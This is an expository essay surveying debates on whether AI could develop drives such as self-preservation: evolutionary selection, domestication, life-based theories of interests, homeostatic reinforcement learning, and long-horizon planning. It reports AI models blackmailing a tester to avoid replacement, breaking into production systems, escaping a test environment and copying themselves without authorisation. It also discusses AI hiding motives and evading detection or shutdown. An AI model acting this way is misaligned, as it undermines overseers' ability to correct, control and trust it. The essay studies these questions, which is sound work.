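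Boudry is less willing to accept the instrumental argument. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that it "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". Elsewhere he cites chess computers as evidence, since they have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess engine only evaluates board positions, so it couldn't show a tendency to protect itself no matter how strong it became.

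Heylighen objects instead that to maximise any realistic goal, a machine would have to evaluate more interacting possibilities than any physical computer could get through. He concludes that machines won't converge on the same means. This argument works against a perfect maximiser but is weaker against an ordinary planner, because people can tell that losing their job would make it hard to pay the rent without considering every possible future.

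Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. He says that those who expect dangerous agency must show that it appears in *all* sufficiently capable AI, whereas he has to show only that some capable designs avoid it. One safe design would refute the claim that danger is inevitable, but we still wouldn't know what to expect, because other people could build something else.

### Hendrycks's case that AI will evolve

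The view also assumes that AI doesn't evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will. Evolution doesn't require DNA, or even reproduction in the usual sense. It requires three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Individuals vary. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because armies, companies and private users will want different things from them.
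2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse parameters, designs and data, and one agent can imitate another.
3. Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the more useful agent, and competitors copy it.

Web browsers already meet these conditions. Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, and people abandoned it. Microsoft then moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

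Hendrycks thinks that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at others' expense. Such behaviour doesn't require a selfish intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Similarly, Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outcompete one told "never break the law", because it has every option the law-abiding agent has and a few more.

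He supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how much the trait and the number of copies vary together. The second measures changes that arise in copying, and is zero if copies are exact.

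Suppose half of a population of agents are strict about the law (*z* = 0) and half are lax (*z* = 1). In this invented example, customers make one copy of each strict agent and an average of 1.5 copies of each lax one. The average number of copies is 1.25, and the covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.125, so the lax share rises by 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60% in one generation. Since developers can produce new versions quickly, many generations might pass before anyone noticed the trend. Hendrycks expects competition to keep favoring lax agents, because companies that hold back will lose to companies that don't.

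### How breeders select for docility

The equation also applies when customers dislike lax agents. If they copy every strict agent once but only half of the lax ones, the lax share falls from 50% to 33%. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which way selection will go.

The central objection in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) is similar. They accept that AI development may meet the three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies, and over many generations this produced meek, obedient dogs. They say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody is choosing which variants survive and reproduce.

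To make the difference more precise, they use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One is how faithfully individuals copy their traits. Another is whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step. A third is whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck, and a fourth is whether only some parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do in an animal. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they spread but don't mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring.

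Boudry and Friederich add several dimensions on which AI differs from wild animals.

| | Wild animals | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Where do traits come from? | Almost entirely from parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| How large are the changes? | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design |
| Does anyone foresee their effects? | No | Partly |
| Who decides what gets copied? | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

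They consider the last row the most important. An animal population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates. By the same standard, present AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, copy and release.

Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits will follow the breeders' wishes, and they see no general reason for breeders to want a machine that puts its own survival first.

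Hendrycks would reply that companies in a race can't do as they wish. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and more ways to fail. AI also differs from aviation in that customers can see a plane crash but would have nothing to react to if an AI system misbehaved only when unobserved.

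Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands what its breeders want and hides its true motives. They answer that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so the hiding cannot explain how those motives arose. This is a good answer to someone who relies on evolution alone. But a motive for hiding could also come from instrumental reasoning about some other goal, which they expressly leave outside the scope of their paper.

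A recent experiment suggests another difficulty for breeders. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents solve arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on the same Anthropic model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but every token of output cost 1. The agents never learned the rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

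Over 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, where the rule encouraged shorter answers, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a third condition, the experimenters removed agents at random. Accuracy rose to 67%, so the way the model rewrote prompts can't explain the fall in the second market.

This happened because working through a sum takes tokens. At the second market's prices, an agent that writes 310 tokens a round loses 210 units each round and is bankrupt by the fifth, while one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth. Careful agents therefore died out, even though nobody had set out to reward carelessness. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy changed because it covaried with survival.

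This is evidence that whoever sets the selection rule can get traits they didn't have in mind. It isn't evidence that selfishness will evolve, because the agents became brief and wrong but not attached to their own existence. A real customer would also notice arithmetic that was wrong nine times in ten. A breeder would have more trouble with a harmful trait that was hard to see and came with something customers wanted.

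### Breeders, ecosystems and digital parasites

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher reopened the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry and Friederich draw much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

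Some evidence about what can happen in an ecosystem comes from decades of experiments with digital organisms. The best-known is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created on a laptop. Its organisms were small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the only pressure was to copy quickly, so the programs became shorter, because short programs take less time to copy. Then some began to run the copying instructions of other programs instead of their own. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that these parasites were then exploited by other parasites, and that forms of immunity, a primitive kind of sex, and cooperation also appeared.

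Ray hadn't written any parasites, and no program in Tierra was intelligent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that competition among self-copying programs can produce selfish behaviour without planning or understanding. We can learn little from it about how such competition might begin, because Ray gave his programs the ability to copy themselves and a closed world to do it in.

Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), also doubt that breeding will stay safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't help the animals outwit people. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may close "the very gap that enables human control". According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, an organism doesn't need superior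 intelligence to exploit another, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

Boudry replies that a greater ability to escape doesn't bring a wish to escape. That is correct, but if a system acquired such a wish through imitation, faulty rewards or instrumental reasoning, selection for intelligence would have made the system better at acting on it.

They also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues point out that when developers publish a model's parameters, thousands of people can copy and modify it, and some will select for addictiveness or for the ability to get past filters. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers bred crops without any central plan. He likens someone who breeds an addictive chatbot to a tobacco company, because the harm comes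 from human motives. Much of this disagreement is about what to call the process, since the chatbot would be just as addictive under either label. Boudry's label is more accurate because people are still choosing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that improves coding agents, has prompted a similar disagreement. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see such methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents get new versions.

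### How near the danger is

They all agree that AI reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that systems shaped by many generations of open competition would resist being switched off, much as people resist being killed. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody wants them to.

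Such agents would be hard to remove, because an imperfect attempt to destroy them favours the ones that can evade it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a million copies and only 1,000 can evade detection. A sweep destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, leaving 9,990 ordinary and 500 evasive. After a second sweep, about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones remain. The population is far smaller, but most of the survivors can evade detection, and they can multiply again.

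Boudry expects a long arms race to follow, but no catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without taking over every machine, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks docile AI could help hunt down feral AI. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. According to the centre's announcement, there is more reason for concern because AI and people depend on some of the same resources, and an efficient self-copying system might sooner or later divert what people need to live.

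Boudry's commentary in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to such a state. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which invokes the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replied on his own site that the principle has a poor record. He blames it for resistance to nuclear power, which led to many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for pauses in the use of a Covid vaccine. Still, he accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would also be a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a source of energy.

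Their more specific argument is that as AI grows more complex, people can judge it only by its behaviour, and their tests may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, while 100 million tasks in actual use would bring about 100 disasters. Boudry answers that dog breeders, who knew nothing about genes, also judged by behaviour. But a dangerous dog could bite only the people near it, whereas developers may run the same model in millions of places. The problem is serious for any complex tool, whether or not it evolves.

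On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves, sometimes unprompted or without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. In their original paper, they had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage with an immensely long history of selection in the wild, while AI has none. They reply that they meant the comparison as an argument for regulating known dangers early.

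Evolution requires both copying and heritable differences that affect which copies spread. Boudry writes of thousands or even millions of generations before selfish drives appear. But AI could evolve faster than animals, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself without waiting for lucky mutations. The agents in the simulated market changed greatly in 25 rounds, though they did so using abilities the model already had. A new drive might take much longer to appear, and nobody has measured how long.

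Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose replacing general impressions with an assessment of five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next;
- whether anything changes them along the way;
- whether some versions do better than others and spread;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing or other means of acting on the world.

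They would require developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Some of the conditions for a feral lineage already occur together. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. The agent would still need to make copies that people didn't control, and find computers to run them on, before it could start such a lineage.

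## The view that only living things can have interests

Boudry and Müller's group both think selection could give software a drive to survive, though they disagree about how soon. Some philosophers and biologists think that even a program that had copied itself across the internet for a century would have nothing to gain or lose, because it would not be alive.

Their argument has four steps:

1. An organism consists of parts that wear out, and it has to keep rebuilding them with matter and energy from outside.
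2. If it stops doing this for good, it ceases to exist. It doesn't just sit there switched off.
3. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad, by a standard that nobody had to set. Sugar is good for a hungry bacterium even if no one is watching.
4. A program doesn't rebuild itself or the computer it runs on, and it is the same program whether or not it is running. It does well or badly only by the standards of the people who wrote it or use it.

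### Jonas's torpedo

The argument owes most to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who set it out in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He was answering Wiener and others who explained purposeful behaviour by feedback. A homing torpedo senses its target, compares the target's position with its own heading and turns to reduce the error. Jonas asked whether the purpose could belong to anything in the torpedo. He thought sensing and moving weren't enough without a centre of "concern" between them. A feedback mechanism still exists when it is at rest, but for an organism, "to be going is its very existence".

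Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An animal isn't tied to any particular matter, because food and air pass through it all its life, but it dies if that flow stops.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied this to robots. Many roboticists of the time hoped that giving a machine a body, sensors and motors would make the world meaningful to it. Froese and Ziemke thought these were necessary but not sufficient. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs, labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they think it is only a metaphor to say that the robot drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, so it has nothing to be concerned about.

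They explain what a robot would need instead by drawing on the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which in turn regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules that metabolism needs from leaking away.

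Self-production alone provides a crude standard, because the cell either holds together or doesn't. Froese and Ziemke therefore add a second requirement from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. The system must also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. Things can be better or worse for it by degrees only if it can do this.

The limits must also be the system's own. Suppose a robot on a table has to keep moving without falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on the left half, crossing the middle would count as a failure, although nothing about the robot had changed.

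Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers can't install interests directly and would have to create conditions in which an agent forms and maintains itself. They call this the "hard problem" of this kind of AI. Breeding robot controllers by simulated evolution wouldn't solve it, because the experimenter still supplies the individuals that compete. Froese and Ziemke also admit that the link between self-maintenance and meaning doesn't follow by strict logic, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

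### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extended the argument to language models. He drew three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in a tightly regulated internal fluid. The membrane regulates this fluid by controlling what goes in and out, and metabolism makes the membrane. The cell's primary goal is to keep this process going. Nobody gave it that goal, whereas people give an algorithm its instructions, data and objective. Jaeger says this is true even of a language model, whose objective of continuing text is extremely general.

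The second difference is embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the genes encode the enzymes that read them, so the "software" helps build the machine that runs it. Putting a program in a robot doesn't remove this difference, because engineers still have to provide the sensors and motors.

Jaeger's third difference is that an algorithm operates in a "small world" of code and formatted data, where every problem has a precise definition, while an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading. The organism must work out for itself what is relevant. He concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

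The third difference is mainly about ability, and it has held up least well. Jaeger thought that algorithms could not compete with people on ill-defined problems, but AI agents now complete many research tasks that would take a person hours, without anyone spelling out the steps. He could reply that people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. That may be true, but it concerns who sets the goals. A machine could become very good at handling ambiguity without having anything to lose.

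The first difference matters more, but it combines the claim that an algorithm's goals come from outside with the claim that nothing is at stake for it. If biologists built a bacterium from scratch and designed it to seek sugar, its goal would come from them, but it would still starve without sugar. So having something at stake doesn't depend on where a goal came from.

Jaeger also points out that people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. Some living things can also stop and start again, since clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them. But a thawed embryo has to keep rebuilding itself or die, while a running program can do its work without doing anything to keep itself running.

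### Owning a goal by questioning it

Other critics think machines lack reflection. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that people make a plan their own by being able to question it. Someone whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the obstacles are only technical or whether the plan was a bad idea. If they think it through and carry on, they become responsible for the plan in a way they weren't when they were just following someone else's.

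Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra, a student at Oxford, call language models "plot extenders". In their view, a model continues the story begun in its context, but it can't experience that story as absurd and so begin to question it. They don't think a body or access to tools would be enough to change this, because an agent could keep taking in new information without ever questioning its plan.

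Archer and Suhendra apply this to two well-known incidents. An Anthropic model blackmailed an employee in a test to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Archer and Suhendra see these as signs of how far the models still are from general intelligence, rather than as rebellion. They find the usual fear of rogue AI contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to see that it has taken an order absurdly literally.

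The contradiction disappears if a machine can see that an order is absurd without caring. GPT-4o could explain to Thorstad why it shouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, so models can at least produce the right judgement when asked. Archer and Suhendra could reply that this was just another plot, about a responsible assistant. But if they would give that reply whatever a model did, it is hard to see what would be evidence that a model had questioned its goal.

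*AI is not an agent*, a post on the Oxford Internet Institute's website (Margaryan, 2025), takes a similar view of agency. Margaryan says that agency requires forethought, intention, and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and that machines currently lack these. It is now doubtful that machines lack forethought, at least if it means working out steps in advance. Margaryan mainly worries that people who describe software as an agent or a collaborator may lose sight of who is in charge of it, which is a good reason to choose words carefully whatever machines turn out to be capable of.

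Neither account is about interests in the sense of having something to gain or lose. Reflection may make a person answerable for a goal, but a being can have interests without it. A newborn baby can't question its goals or take responsibility for them, yet it needs milk and has a great deal at stake.

### Does it have to be alive?

Jaeger writes that living matter differs from non-living matter in "organization rather than composition". Functionalists can use this against him. They hold that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, whatever the parts are made of, and having interests could depend on the same thing. A machine of plastic and copper would then have interests if it had the right organisation.

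Froese and Ziemke explain that Varela kept "autopoiesis" for self-producing chemical systems but defined a broader kind of autonomy, which he also found in nervous systems, immune systems and even societies. If a society can be autonomous in this sense, a sufficiently unusual machine probably can too.

It is less clear whether a simulation would count. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production but doubts they can capture everything about a living system. If a simulated cell falls apart, the chip running it is in no danger. A committed functionalist would answer that the cell is in danger in its own world, much as Ray's digital organisms were when they competed for memory. Froese and Ziemke report that researchers in their own tradition disagree about this.

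A physical machine that had to rebuild its own parts would avoid the dispute. Jaeger's objections to such a machine are mostly practical. Its software would need to produce its own hardware, and he knew of no materials flexible enough for this. He expected that if anyone ever created general intelligence, it would come from a biological laboratory.

A more basic doubt is whether self-maintenance produces interests even in organisms. *Living systems*, a philosophical paper on this tradition, criticises the inference from how organisms interact with their surroundings to claims about their purposes. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing in fuel and air, but few people think that a draught is bad for the flame. Jaeger replies that a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't build the structures that channel its energy. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why building such structures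 should make anything good or bad for a cell.

Froese and Ziemke rely partly on experience. We know that things matter to us, and we see other animals as beings to whom things matter. This argument is persuasive for dogs but much less so for bacteria. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) makes a related claim, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, life could be necessary for things to matter *to* a system, even if some machines could meet the weaker condition that things matter *for* them.

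### Giving a machine something to maintain

Some researchers have used the argument to guide the design of machines. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines whose overarching goal is self-preservation, based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature and chemistry within the range that allows life.

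According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio would build such robots from soft materials containing electronic sensors. A metal robot that people keep charged and in good repair doesn't need to monitor its own condition, but a soft one could detect a cut in its "skin" and start a repair. They expect these sensor signals to work like feelings. They also think a robot concerned with its own survival might solve problems its designers hadn't foreseen and discover its basic goals for itself.

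A mathematical model of such a motive already existed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the state of the body. They call the body's distance from its ideal state the "drive", D, and define the reward, *r*, as the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

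D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the state of the body, made up of quantities hᵢ such as blood sugar and temperature. Each has an ideal level, or set point, hᵢ\*. K is the change an outcome brings, and *n* and *m* control the shape of the drive.

Suppose a single quantity has a set point of 100, *n* and *m* both equal 1, and a meal adds 30. An animal at 60 goes to 90, so its drive falls from 40 to 10 and the reward is 30. If it starts at 90, the same meal takes it past the set point to 120, so its drive rises from 10 to 20 and the reward is −10.

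With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the model also captures how hunger makes food more attractive. A snack that adds 10 units brings a reward of 700 to an animal at 60 but only 300 to one at 80. If the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the snack's reward falls to about 427, because thirst makes up much of the animal's drive.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that condition, an animal at 100 could drop to 20 and recover without reducing its total reward, since the loss of 80 and the later gain of 80 would cancel out. If each step into the future cuts a reward's weight by a tenth, a gain of 80 one step later is worth only 72, so the animal loses 8 overall.

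The model can also learn to act before a deficit appears. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the signal without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because their bodies had learned to prepare for the drop. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response.

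*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes how researchers have since combined the model with larger neural networks. For example, simulated bodies learn to move simply because the food is somewhere else. An agent may also let one quantity get worse for a while to bring another back to normal, as an animal does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. Yoshida and colleagues see robots as a promising application.

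All this makes a machine behave more as if it had needs, but doesn't settle whether it has any. In the simple case above, 60 is a deficit only because the set point is 100. If the programmer changes the set point to 20, the same software will avoid food until its level falls to 20, which used to count as starvation. An animal can't live at whatever level someone chooses for it. Froese and Ziemke would say the model needs a body that really does fall apart.

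Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, partly do this by making their simulated agents vulnerable, so that recovery is harder for an agent in a bad state. In one of their worlds, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until a partner feeds it. But the programmer wrote that rule too, and when an agent "dies" the simulation restarts. A physical robot that damaged itself beyond repair by failing to meet its needs would be a better test.

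### Whether a machine with nothing at stake is safe

Jaeger concludes that a general AI acting on its own against human wishes is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry about the effects of narrow AI. This doesn't follow from his argument, because a machine can do harm without being concerned about anything, as Jonas's torpedo does when it sinks a ship. The instrumental argument for self-preservation doesn't assume that a machine cares about its existence either.

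The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes that argument in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. Drawing on Di Paolo's work, the essay replies that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not just a means to other goals. That may be true of a creature that cares about its existence. But a machine that doesn't care could resist being shut down just as effectively if staying on helped it reach some other goal.

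Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a better objection in the same essay. She says that people don't gather all the world's resources before fetching a cup of coffee, so there is no reason to assume that intelligence works this way. Her objection is about how machines will plan, and it would apply whether or not the machines were alive. She also warns that today's systems could do catastrophic harm if people gave them access to a bank account, even if the systems were only playing a role.

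A machine with something at stake would be less useful than a tool. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them but which overheats when it does. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. Such a machine would also have a reason, independent of any task, to avoid being switched off.

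The deficit model offers some reassurance because it describes needs that can be met. Bostrom's paperclip maker can always find a use for more resources, but an agent that has eaten enough loses reward by eating more. However, an agent that anticipates future hunger might still want to store food, and the model doesn't limit how much it stores or how hard it guards the store.

In the passages that Science News quotes, Man and Damasio respond to the danger by proposing two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They argue that linking a robot's feelings to those of others would make it behave ethically.

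Yoshida and Man later tested a simple version of this idea. One simulated agent controls the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that can't feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and if it is high, it has a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step the agent goes without food. The agent with the food is rewarded for reducing its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when its energy is low.

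Agents that looked after only themselves rarely shared food, and letting them see their partner's energy level made little difference. They shared reliably only when the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to their own, because this changed what they gained from sharing. In a single step where the partner's energy is low and the agent's is high, the agent loses about 0.3 on average by passing food, because its own energy might drop. An agent with the added drive also gains about 1.5 from the partner's recovery, while one without it gains nothing, even if it can see that the partner is starving.

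This supports part of Man and Damasio's proposal, since it was the link that made agents share. But a machine won't develop empathy just because it has needs and understands those of others. Someone has to build empathy in and decide how much the other's welfare counts. In further tests, the agent had to infer its partner's state from outward expressions, which it learned to do from how its own states produced them. This would be harder for a robot dealing with people, because their bodies are very different from its own. If the robot could influence people's expressions, it could also earn the same reward by making them look content as by helping them.

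## The view that wanting comes with long-range planning

A machine might come to want things by getting good at long tasks, even without a body or an evolutionary past. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, argued this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, AI was poor at large engineering projects and at writing long series of books, and it didn't behave as though it wanted much. Soares called these "more-or-less the same fact". He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI became good at such tasks without coming to want more.

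He means wanting in the behavioural sense, in which a machine wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. His example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say that it did, without claiming to know what was going on inside it.

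### Why nobody can write out a long plan in advance

Soares thinks that no complete plan is possible for hard tasks in a surprising world, so a machine could not just write one and leave people to carry it out, as a route finder does.

Suppose a biologist wants a plan for ten experiments, each with three possible outcomes, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. The series can turn out in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. A plan that covered them all would need 29,524 instructions about which experiment to run next, whereas a biologist who decides along the way makes only ten choices. A series of twenty experiments could turn out in about 3.5 billion ways.

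A computer could easily store 59,049 branches, but working out what goes in them is harder. As Soares points out, the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the theory. A planner working in advance would have to do this rethinking for every result that might occur, including all those that never do. Waiting and thinking only about the results that come in takes far less work. Even a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of the game, because it has to see how the opponent replies.

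A machine that completes the task must therefore keep running, notice when something goes wrong and find another way to the same target. If it changed targets at every obstacle, it would rarely finish. Soares calls such a machine a "wrench-remover", after the idiom of throwing a wrench into a plan. He worries that it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

### How training might produce wanting

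In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a machine could learn to want things. *The Road to Wanting*, from the supplement, treats wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat is near the bottom of the scale. It will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at a low reading.

Some insects do only a little better. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out to fetch the cricket. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside. He did this forty times, and each time she dragged the cricket back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and pulled the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares say the second wasp behaved as though she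 had learned from failure and was trying to achieve something, while the first seemed to be following a script.

They think evolution and training both favour this kind of flexibility because it works in more situations. A driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make only one journey, while one who has learned the street map can plan new ones. Even a little planning is useful, which is why mice have bigger brains than spiders. Training on hard tasks could therefore gradually strengthen a system's planning, making its behaviour look more and more like wanting.

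The system might not end up wanting what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people only for leaving descendants, but they came to want hot meals, sharp axes and popular friends. These desires led to more descendants until people invented birth control. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training could favour a persistent machine with the wrong target, because persistence helps even when the target is slightly wrong. They expect harder tasks to produce stronger drives. They aren't sure that curing Alzheimer's disease would take a dogged, strategic AI, but they think curing ageing would.

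The driver illustrates why training should produce planning, but the ability to plan doesn't come with a particular goal. The driver can plan a route to the airport today and to the dentist tomorrow, and a language model can likewise take a new goal from each prompt.

Training could still leave a model with a general tendency to finish whatever it has started. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1, trained on general puzzles rather than hacking, got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This persistence is wanting in the behavioural sense, although people had set the goal.

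### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, partly because he expects training to produce systems that want reward. But he thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and doing long tasks.

Christiano distinguished wanting X from being good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" To tell them apart, one can ask the same system about a different goal, Y. Suppose a museum asks a model how to attract more visitors and, a month later, when the galleries are too crowded, how to attract fewer. If the model gives good advice both times, it has shown skill at planning and no attachment to either outcome. If its advice on reducing the crowds kept bringing people in, the museum would have reason to suspect that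 the model wanted visitors.

Christiano also accused Soares of using two definitions of wanting. In the first, a system "wants" X if, when prompted to get X, it proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles. People can then change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about danger depend on a second kind of wanting, which people can't control or test. Christiano thought Soares had shown only that long tasks require the first kind, but had drawn conclusions that need the second. In the terms used earlier, a given goal is enough for the first kind.

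This also weakens the argument from branching plans. Instead of asking for a plan with 59,049 branches, the biologist could give the system the latest results before each of the ten experiments and ask what to do next. The biologist could remember the target or write it in a notebook. So the number of branches shows that something has to keep thinking during the task, but not that it has to want the result.

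Soares had considered such an arrangement, in which the system receives observations as they come in and returns one action at a time. He argued that people may not understand why they are taking those actions, and that calling the system an "oracle" (a system that only answers questions) gives them false comfort. That is a good reason not to follow its advice blindly. But the advice would be dangerous in the way he fears only if the system were using it to pursue something else, and the need to think as it goes doesn't explain why it would.

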